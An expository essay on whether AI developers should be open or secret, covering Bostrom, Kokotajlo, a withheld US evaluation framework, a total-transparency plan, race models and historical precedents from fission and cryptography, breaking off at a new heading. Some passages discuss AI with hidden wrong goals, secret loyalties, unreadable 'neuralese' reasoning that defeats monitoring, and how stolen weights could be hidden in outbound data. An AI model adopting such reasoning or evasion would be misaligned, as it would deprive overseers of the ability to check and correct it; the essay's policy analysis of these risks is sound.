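Participants in the same debate disagreed about which danger is worse. One feared good people who might make a permanent mistake more than bad people, who would only want to rule the Earth for a while. The defender of openness thought most individuals had more to fear from an AI that worked perfectly for somebody else. People who fear mistakes tend to want fewer developers, while those who fear a successful AI in the wrong hands tend to want more.

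### Many AIs as a check on a dangerous one

Musk and Altman hoped that wide distribution of AI would protect people from both dangers. In their interview with Levy, they argued that many AIs would restrain a bad one. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Musk said that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

Bostrom agreed that openness made it less likely that one small group would capture all the benefits, but he did not think it followed that competing AIs would restrain one another for humanity's sake. Competition among modern humans did little for the other hominid species that once lived alongside them. AIs copied from one design may also all have the same flaw. Open code makes this more likely, because laboratories can use it instead of developing their own.

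Suppose there are ten AIs, and each has a 10% chance of a flaw that makes it uncontrollable:

| How the ten AIs came about | Chance that at least one is flawed | Chance that all ten are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent designs | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Ten copies of one design | 10% | 10% |

Musk and Altman's argument depends on AIs being designed independently, but a laboratory that releases its code encourages copies. Among independently designed AIs, a bad one is likely to appear, but there will almost certainly be sound ones to oppose it. Copies of a single design are less likely to go wrong, but if one does, the others share its flaw, so no sound AI is left to contain it.

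The sound AIs must also be able to defeat the harmful ones. Bostrom imagined a cheap engineered organism that could devastate the natural environment and had no affordable defense. If many independent groups could make it, he expected someone to release it eventually, by accident or on purpose. Adding more well-behaved groups would not prevent this.

He could imagine AIs with different goals competing for customers as companies do. But companies compete under a state that enforces the law. Without a state strong enough to enforce the law on AIs, he suggested, people might resemble the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sought safety by siding with a strong coalition.

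Openness may not spread power as widely as Musk hoped. Rich companies and governments could still get more computing power and data than anyone else, so Bostrom expected openness to favour existing powers if hardware is what limits AI.

He expected the opposite if hardware is plentiful and the last step is a single idea. In a closed race, every team has to make all the discoveries itself, which gives large teams a great advantage. If all the earlier discoveries are public, a handful of people have some chance of making the last one. For now, hardware looks like the tighter limit, which favours existing powers.

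### Openness about the project without the code

Most of these objections are to releasing code and weights. They are weaker against disclosing what a laboratory is building, what it is for and how its makers know that it is safe. Bostrom, who was wary of sharing code, gave further reasons for being open about these things.

A laboratory that is open about its goals and who controls it gains support if those goals are widely attractive. Competitors that expect to benefit from its success also have less to lose, so they may feel less pressure to cut corners on safety. Bostrom suggested strengthening that expectation through shared stock ownership, joint research and pledges to cooperate. He also wanted outsiders to contribute their own work on safety methods as well as read the results.

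Disclosing capabilities, about which Bostrom had mixed views, would let a government see exactly when to take over a leading project. Publishing the code, by contrast, leaves a government less to seize. Bostrom also described a disagreement over who should be told. Some people would inform only experts and officials because they fear a heated and unhelpful public debate. Others think the stakes are too high to leave the decisions to programmers, executives and government insiders.

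Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, used to think that openness was bad because it would intensify the race. He explained why he had changed his mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He expected a company that built AGI to keep it secret for some months while using it to automate research. He guessed that leading capabilities at the time typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of them. He thought companies would try to lengthen that gap because they feared public anger, competitors and governments that might slow them down.

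During those months, only a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to dismiss. They might have to decide, for example, whether to pay for an expensive redesign that would let people monitor the AI's thoughts, or whom the AI should obey if the company and the government disagreed. Kokotajlo thought the most likely outcome was a superhuman AI that had the wrong goals but that this group believed was safe. If the AI had the right goals, the group would have unprecedented power. Even decent people might be afraid to give it up, in case they were tried for their earlier reckless decisions.

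He expected companies to tell the White House, even if their leaders had bad intentions. A president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew of it would probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

Kokotajlo gave two main reasons for his change of mind. First, he had come to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could whether or not anyone announced a milestone, and that the Chinese government would find out through spying anyway. Second, he thought he had underestimated the danger of concentrated power. He used to think good people should reach AGI first, but now expected even they would be tempted to abuse it.

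Kokotajlo still did not want terrorists to have the weights. As a compromise, he proposed letting the public know what the latest systems can do and watch the people making the decisions. Scientists would be able to study the models and criticise the safety case, the developer's written argument that a system is safe. Once its models passed agreed thresholds, a company would publish the best test scores of its internal systems. It would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use, and let employees criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. He estimated that ten to a thousand times as much brainpower would then go into checking the safety case.

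Without rules of this kind, a company could probably keep an AGI to itself for a while. Secrecy has some practical obstacles, since investors like to see customers, large data centres are hard to hide and employees talk. But a company whose AI does most of the research can tell fewer employees about it and sell an older model in the meantime. Kokotajlo mentioned that concealment would be difficult if the system had to learn from millions of customers.

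His claim that announcements hardly affect the race is the weakest part of his case, because rivals learn from announcements what is worth funding. A state with a good intelligence service could learn this by spying more easily than a competing company could. One commenter on the essay objected that whoever sets the AI's goals will hold the power, and that an informed government might simply take over that decision. Humanity has no reliable way to combine billions of people's wishes into instructions for an AI, so telling the public would not by itself give people a say.

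### Secret rules in the United States

The US government already keeps some of its AI policy secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went over the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies on 4 August, but did not plan to publish it. Companies that were not invited did not know what was in it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

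Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement it had reached with the nonprofit in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October and the index that came with it. Officials had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page:

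| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding them |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged internal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI laboratories which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

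The government gave the draft order as its record of the legal authority for the framework, so the public cannot read that either.

Some of these grounds are stronger than others. The messages draw on companies' customer lists, which may be real trade secrets. The administration also has a plausible reason for classifying its tests of hacking ability, since a developer could train a model to do well on tests it had seen. Hiding the rules themselves is harder to justify, because officials had already shown them to a group of competing companies. In August a White House official described the framework as unclassified, according to The Next Web, but in October the government relied partly on the exemption for classified information. It may have classified some or all of the document in between.

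Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, complained on Protect Democracy's behalf that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The process is voluntary on paper, but in June the administration used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market, which gives other companies a reason to cooperate. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework.

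In June, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on the models it reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Outsiders could not tell if officials had favoured anyone, which supports Hibbard's point about agents, though none of this proves that they have. The framework also covers only closed models, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), so a developer could put an equally capable model online for anyone to download without going through the review.

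### Total research transparency

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed a far more open arrangement than Kokotajlo's compromise of the year before. Its "Plan A" is a scenario that the writers recommend but do not predict, in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Under what the plan calls total research transparency, the leading AI projects make nearly all their research public, including the code, but keep the weights secret, even from the researchers.

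The group's *AI 2040 transparency plan* (2026) divides data centres into two kinds. Inference data centres run approved models for customers. Research data centres are the only places where anyone can train new models, and American and Chinese monitors make sure each company records what it does there.

| Material | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Weights, some training data and some training settings | No human being |
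| Code, prompts and the AIs' written reasoning | People inside the secure research site, and anyone else on request |
| Everything that enters or leaves a research data centre | Everyone |
| Ordinary customers' conversations | Often nobody but the customer, though models at the frontier would keep some records |

Members of the public could also buy computing time in the research data centres and run the same experiments as the companies' staff. They could study a half-trained model, for example, or ask an AI to search the records and write a report.

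The plan limits the data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte a second to make the weights hard to steal. A trillion-parameter model stored as 8-bit numbers takes up about a terabyte, so a thief who had the whole connection could still copy it out in under twelve days. The plan therefore also auctions the connection among many users and publishes a copy of everything sent, so a thief would have to hide the weights inside material that anyone could examine.

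The AI Futures Project expects several benefits. Governments would no longer depend on companies' employees for technical advice about regulating those companies. Independent researchers could study the newest models. If someone trained an AI to be secretly loyal to a company or a president, this would be visible in the training records. Companies would also have less reason to develop dangerous methods. The plan's example is "neuralese", a form of machine reasoning that people cannot read. A company might develop it to get ahead of its competitors, but it would have little reason to if they could all copy it immediately.

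In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) compared that idea with her work at METR, where she had just helped produce a public report on the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Her team had to explain in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish mattered to that risk. It could ask whether a company's models reasoned in neuralese, and all four companies said no. But it could not make open-ended requests, such as asking a company to describe its training process in detail, which might have revealed problems nobody had thought of. For months only a few people at METR could see all the answers, and when they could finally talk to others, new considerations came up immediately.

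### Whether openness can leave room for a pause

Under Plan A, the time for safety work comes from an agreement between two governments instead of one laboratory's lead. Both governments limit the pace of development, and each can check that the other is doing the same. Public research makes this checking easier, because a government that cheated would have to deceive everyone who reads the records as well as a few inspectors.

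If the agreement fails, the pause argument applies in full. A company that adopted total research transparency alone would give away its lead and get no promise of restraint in return. If the two governments' agreement later collapsed, the leading developers would have much the same algorithms, and none of them would be far enough ahead to stop safely.

A secret project outside the agreement would benefit too. The AI Futures Project estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under three levels of secrecy. It calls the figures very rough and says its members are not security experts.

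| Arrangement | Share that leaks | Share a secret project would have to work out itself |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 33% |
| Researchers work inside a secure site but can go home; inspectors publish edited reports | 47% | 53% |
| Researchers cannot leave the site or send information out | 14% | 86% |

On these figures, switching from edited reports to full openness would help a secret project only moderately. Real secrecy would require confining the researchers, which would leave outsiders little way to judge whether their work was safe. The AI Futures Project's main precaution is to restrict the invention of new algorithms, so that fewer can leak. A secret project would also need many chips and would not have the weights. The group chose openness because it thinks bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects. Someone who thinks a secret project could succeed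 with few chips would choose differently.

The plan may also discourage companies from studying their models' misbehaviour, because every result would be public and the findings would embarrass them. The AI Futures Project expects the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the plan. Cotra called it "a very tall order" because it would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited arrangement, built on audits by outside organisations such as METR. Those auditors might still have to negotiate with each company over what they may see and publish.

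## Models and experiments on races between developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had already modelled part of Bostrom's worry about close races mathematically. In *Racing to the Precipice*, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and the model calculates how much safety each would give up to win. A journal published the paper in 2016, and several later models build on it.

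### How the model works

Each team starts with a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The chance of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. If that is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that the AI works as intended and a 30% chance of disaster.

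A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity", or how much it minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, represents how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. A team can add at most one point to its score by abandoning safety, which is a lot if capabilities range from 0 to 1 but little if they range from 0 to 10.

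Armstrong and his colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the second team:

safety of the winner = Δ / *e* if Δ is smaller than *e*, and 1 otherwise

Suppose that *e* is 0.5 and two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3. If the leader chose complete safety, its score would be 0.5. The other team could beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8, which would raise its payoff from the 0.5 it gets for losing to nearly 0.8. To be sure of winning, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The second team then gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by losing, and could win only with a safety level, and so a payoff, below 0.2. The leader wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5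 or more, it could have been completely safe.

To find the risk before anyone knows the capabilities, Armstrong and his colleagues averaged over all the possible leads. For *n* teams, with µ at least as large as *e*, the chance of disaster is

1 − µ / (*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ)

For two teams, the risk simplifies to *r* − *r*²/3, where *r* is *e*/µ. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 2, the risk is 23%. With five teams and the same values, it is 45%, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival.

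### Why knowing more can raise the risk

The paper compares teams that know everyone's capability with teams that know only their own, and with teams that do not know even that. Two pairs of teams show what changes, again with *e* = 0.5 and µ = 2:

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if neither knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.7 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
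| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 0% |

A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning. If it cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, that chance rises to about 55%, but its expected payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.72 because it now risks a disaster in races it would have won anyway. Both teams therefore keep their safety at 1.

When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team expects to lose, so it has little to lose by cutting precautions. In this example, a team with a capability below 1.5 chooses a safety level of two-thirds of its capability. A stronger team expects to win and keeps all its precautions. A win can therefore be dangerous only if both teams are weak, like the pair at 0.9 and 0.3.

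If everyone's capability is public, that pair is safe, because the weaker team can see that taking risks isn't worthwhile. But the pair at 1.8 and 1.7 can see how close they are, and the leader gives up most of its safety to stay ahead. Across all possible pairs, dangerous wins are less common when capabilities are public than when they are private (44% of races instead of 56%), but their average risk is higher (52% instead of 33%).

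Public information is not always the worst case:

| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (*e*) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but also the least realistic. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the state of AI research at the time, when nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Developers now test their models constantly and publish many of the scores, so the useful comparison for them is between private and public information. Which of these is safer depends on how much a team gains by cutting corners and how much it minds losing.

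### What shared code would change

Information in this model means knowledge of how far ahead each team is, not of how a rival's system works, so the result is not evidence against publishing code. In the model, publishing code would affect rivals' capability, because it would give them the leader's know-how, though not its computers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets capability as how quickly a team could develop AI with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions.

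Suppose that capability is the sum of know-how and computing power, and that the leader has 1.0 of know-how and 0.5 of computing power. If it publishes everything it knows, the effect depends on who its rival is (*e* is still 0.5, and capabilities are public):

| Rival's know-how and computing power | Risk before the release | Risk after the release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 60% | 100% |
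| 0.6 and 0.8 | 80% | 40% |

In the top two rows, the release narrows the lead and raises the risk, as Bostrom feared. Disaster is certain when two teams are exactly equal, but this is an artefact of the model's assumption that the smallest advantage decides the race. In the bottom row, the rival has much more computing power and overtakes the developer that published. The risk falls because the race now has a clearer leader, though that leader could be anyone.

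A release might also affect enmity. Armstrong and his colleagues listed sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to build trust between teams, along with joint projects and common aims. In the formula for two teams, risk depends on *e* and µ only through their ratio. So if a release halves every difference in capability, enmity must also halve to keep the risk the same, which is a lot to expect from one release.

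Developers can reduce enmity without sharing any code. Bova and his colleagues added to the model a "windfall clause" under which every team pledges part of its winnings to good causes. If the teams at 1.5 and 1.3 each pledge half, and value a donated prize at 80% of one they keep, the risk falls from 60% to 28%.

Nobody has measured enmity between real developers or governments. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests high enmity for the United States. They do not think China yet appears bent on racing to superintelligence. The basic model, however, gives every team the same enmity.

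The model also leaves out two effects of releasing a system. It assumes that outsiders cannot help make the AI safer and that only the winner can cause a disaster, but if the system were published, outsiders could help improve its safety and anyone running it could cause a disaster.

### Luck and catching up

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. It calls a race "decisive" if a small lead nearly guarantees victory. A team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 65% at 6, and 88% at 20.

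This changes the result about information. With *e* = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6. When luck matters more, two closely matched teams gain little by cutting corners and soon stop. Weak teams that cannot see their rivals' capabilities are slower to stop. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities is safer early in a technology's development, when nobody is sure what will work, and that secrecy is safer near the end. Sutskever's plan to share less as AI came closer follows the same pattern, although he was writing about science and code rather than capabilities.

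The researchers illustrate their model with historical examples. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows that secrecy can make a country race against a rival it wrongly believes is ahead. However, the researchers chose their examples to fit the model, so the examples do not test it.

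In another version of the model, the losing team's precautions also affect the risk, as they would if both teams ran risky tests. Each team takes fewer precautions because it receives only part of the benefit of its own care. This version is closer to the situation after a release, when several groups run the same system.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing rival is not very capable, the trailing rival does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Published code could let it catch up. However, according to Emery-Xu and his colleagues, a 2021 model by Stafford and others showed that a larger gap raises the risk between bitter enemies and lowers it between milder rivals.

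### Knowing whether a rival has stopped

In Armstrong's model the teams choose once, so none can slow down in response to a rival. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each advance until they decide to stop for good. A more advanced product earns more, especially if the rival's is worse, but every advance by the leading firm raises the danger of a disaster that ends all profits. Once both firms stop, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

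If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition makes both continue too long, but they eventually stop. With one set of values from the paper, a firm whose rival never got started would stop after 1.9 units of time. Two evenly matched firms could continue until 3.5, when the danger per unit of time is nearly twice as high. They stop then because each knows that the other will notice and stop too.

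This limit can disappear if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops alone falls behind, and remains exposed to the danger its rival is creating, until the rival notices. If noticing takes long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and both may race until disaster is certain. If firms notice sooner, they always stop eventually, though each would rather the other stopped first.

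The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. If each firm thinks its rival would probably never stop, both race to disaster. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster news can make matters worse, because a firm then loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. Much faster news makes early stopping possible again.

Teams in Armstrong's model take more risks when they learn that a rival is close behind, but firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model usually take fewer when they can quickly learn that a rival has stopped. A developer could in principle let others verify that it has paused without revealing its latest test scores. Plan A's total research transparency would reveal both the pause and the scores.

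Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible may also discourage racing. In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), countries that are sure it is possible are more inclined to race, and moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which a joint pause makes sense. An announcement that reduces this doubt could therefore encourage racing even if it doesn't describe any methods.

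### When developers choose what to disclose

In the models so far, teams cannot choose what their rivals know. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models firms that can choose whether to disclose an intermediate success that would help a competitor. When the firms are unsure how likely the project is to succeed, they disclose only if the intermediate success comes soon after the start, so voluntary sharing would stop as a race went on.

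*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that has found a danger and must decide whether to warn people about it. The warning contains no technical detail. It lets defenders protect themselves, but a rival can also take it as a sign that the developer has made progress, since advanced projects find more dangers. A developer with a valuable lead loses more if the rival speeds up, so it keeps quiet more often.

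Ding works through an example with invented values, in which an outside reward encourages developers to report:

| | Smaller reward | Larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced developers who report a danger they have found | 18% | 33% |
| Other developers who do | 28% | 50% |
| Chance that a rival speeds up after a warning | 61% | 100% |
| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 |

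Without an outside reward, voluntary warnings always lower the risk in this model, because a developer that shares the harm from an accident issues a warning only if the protection outweighs the extra racing. The larger reward leads developers to issue warnings that do more harm than good. A confidential channel to the defenders works better. Adding one at the smaller reward cuts the chance of a rival speeding up after a public warning to 8% and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

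The sizes of these effects depend on values that Ding made up. The model also assumes that the rival can still catch up, since news of an unbeatable lead would discourage it. At least one developer has reacted to news alone. Ding cites OpenAI's own report that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

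### People playing an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a game for money in which two players ran imaginary companies that raced each other. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed the choices of 338.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player's company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit that round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player in front won 100 units, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level.

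A winner could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group:

| Maximum risk | Players analysed | Unsafe choices from round 2 on | Expected earnings if both always play Safe | Expected earnings if both always play Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
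| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the two groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. A player's taste for gambling, measured beforehand, did not predict Unsafe choices either. Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added that group after seeing the earlier results, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once they adjusted for nationality and other differences, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

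Frequent Unsafe play was sometimes reasonable. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize instead of half. In a nine-round game, that choice carries only a 10% risk, even in the 90% group.

The title's claim about falling behind comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned. They show in a chart, without giving percentages, that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. In their fullest regression, after a round in which both had played Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26%. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have a 57% chance when one step behind. The effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant when they left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). In a simpler regression, where the effect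 of a lead does not depend on what the players had just done, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but not significantly so.

The evidence that players copied each other is better. In the simpler regression, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled after the opponent chose Unsafe. But the effect was much smaller and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057) in another analysis that accounted for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Some of the apparent copying may reflect players who would have been reckless anyway.

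This small online game suggests that people may respond to a rival's risk-taking in a simple setting, and that making the risk larger does not reliably make them careful. It cannot show how often a laboratory would cut corners, because a laboratory has managers, lawyers, investors and a reputation, and makes its decisions over months with billions of dollars at stake. A setback in the game also hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, while a disaster in Armstrong's model hurts everyone.

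The experiment also did not test secrecy or shared code. Every player could see the opponent's last choice, progress and accumulated risk. Researchers could test secrecy by hiding this information from some pairs, and shared code by letting a player who was behind copy the leader's progress.

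## How physics, cryptography, computer security and biology handled dangerous results

Physicists, cryptographers, computer-security researchers and biologists have had to decide whether to publish results that someone might use to do serious harm. They had real enemies to worry about, and historians can now compare some of their fears with what happened.

### Nuclear fission

In December 1938, scientists discovered that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, the chain reaction might power a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, by then in New York, had worried about chain reactions for five years. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep the crucial measurements to themselves. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructed Szilard's efforts from letters and interviews.

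Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered Szilard's proposal with "Nuts!" In March 1939 the Columbia physicists found that each fission released about two neutrons. Fermi still disliked secrecy but gave way to his colleagues and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Szilard's friends then cabled Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris to propose that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to record who had discovered what first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime.

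Leading British physicists promised to support the pact, but Joliot refused to join. He believed in open science, and his group doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. If others published first, the group might also lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken news report made it seem that Americans had already announced the main result. On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Szilard's first attempt at secrecy had delayed the Columbia papers by only a few weeks.

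Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that, unknown to Turner, described the easiest route to a bomb. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to hide a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi kept the measurement secret after Columbia's George Pegram asked him to.

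In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of Turner's route because they had not seen its connection to fission. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee of physicists to review American papers before publication. Authors took part voluntarily, and Breit expected to publish their papers eventually with the original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, about a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

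Weart thought that the carbon measurement might have changed the course of the war. German physicists measured carbon for themselves, concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) argue instead, in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, that the German graphite really was too impure. It contained the equivalent of 6.6 parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, while the American graphites had between 1.4 and 3.4. By February 1942 the German army knew about the impurities but thought it practically impossible to make purer carbon. It was also short of the raw material, coke, which the steel industry needed.

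The Germans might have learned from the American measurement that pure carbon would work, but they would still have had to obtain it. The Americans had no suitable graphite until 1942, when they began using an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. This fits the conclusion of Katja Grace's case study of Szilard, summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation but may have made little difference because it fell far behind for other reasons.

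The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American, British and German journals no longer mentioned fission, and correctly inferred that scientists in those countries were working on it in secret. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet effort. According to *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990), Stalin questioned four leading scientists about a bomb that November and then decided to start a project. A veteran of the project thought Flerov's letter might have played some part, but it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. An AI laboratory that suddenly stops publishing on one subject could give its rivals the same kind of hint.

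### Cryptography

In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a matching private key can decrypt it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea in 1976. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, accepted that the two researchers had used no secret material but still regarded the technique as classified.

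In July 1977, Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that publishing cryptography research could break arms export law. He gave only his home address, but journalists found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and promised to defend the cryptographer Martin Hellman, but added that the university could not go to jail for him. That October, Hellman presented his students' papers for them, and the government took no action.

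George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered him to keep the device secret or face up to two years in prison, but it withdrew the order that June after protests.

The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, wanted a law to restrict cryptographic research but found no political support. He settled for a voluntary arrangement in which researchers sent papers to the agency and to a journal at the same time. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the agency had handled about 46 papers by 1982 and found a security problem in two, which it resolved with everyone's agreement. The agency still worried that the arrangement might miss a major breakthrough.

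Wallerstein noted that cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and that the NSA was expert enough to judge them. AI research is far larger, and many companies do it. Inman recalled that even in cryptography the arrangement "fell apart" after about a decade because people had found so many uses for encryption.

The agency had more influence over research funding and technical standards. It wanted IBM to shorten the key of the Data Encryption Standard, which banks used widely, from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes 256 times less work than trying every 64-bit key. The agency's review of research grants was less reliable, and it approved Ronald Rivest's application without realising that his work would lead to RSA, an encryption system that now protects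 much of the internet.

GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, had already secretly invented public-key cryptography. A textbook on O'Reilly's website dates James Ellis's internal report to 1970 and Clifford Cocks's to 1973. Cocks had proposed a variant of RSA, the algorithm that Rivest and two colleagues at MIT made public in 1977. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) reported that GCHQ revealed its work only in December 1997. GCHQ had kept its reports secret for decades, but academics took only about six years to reach Ellis's idea and four to reach Cocks's.

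Inman later said that people had adopted strong encryption more slowly than he expected, so the damage to American spying was smaller than he had feared. He had also come to share Hellman's worry that weak encryption threatened national security, and gave the theft of F-35 fighter designs as an example. Hellman would still have published most of his work, but he thought he had listened to his ego and then found reasons to do what he wanted. He said he might have done the same with something as bad as nuclear weapons.

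### Software flaws

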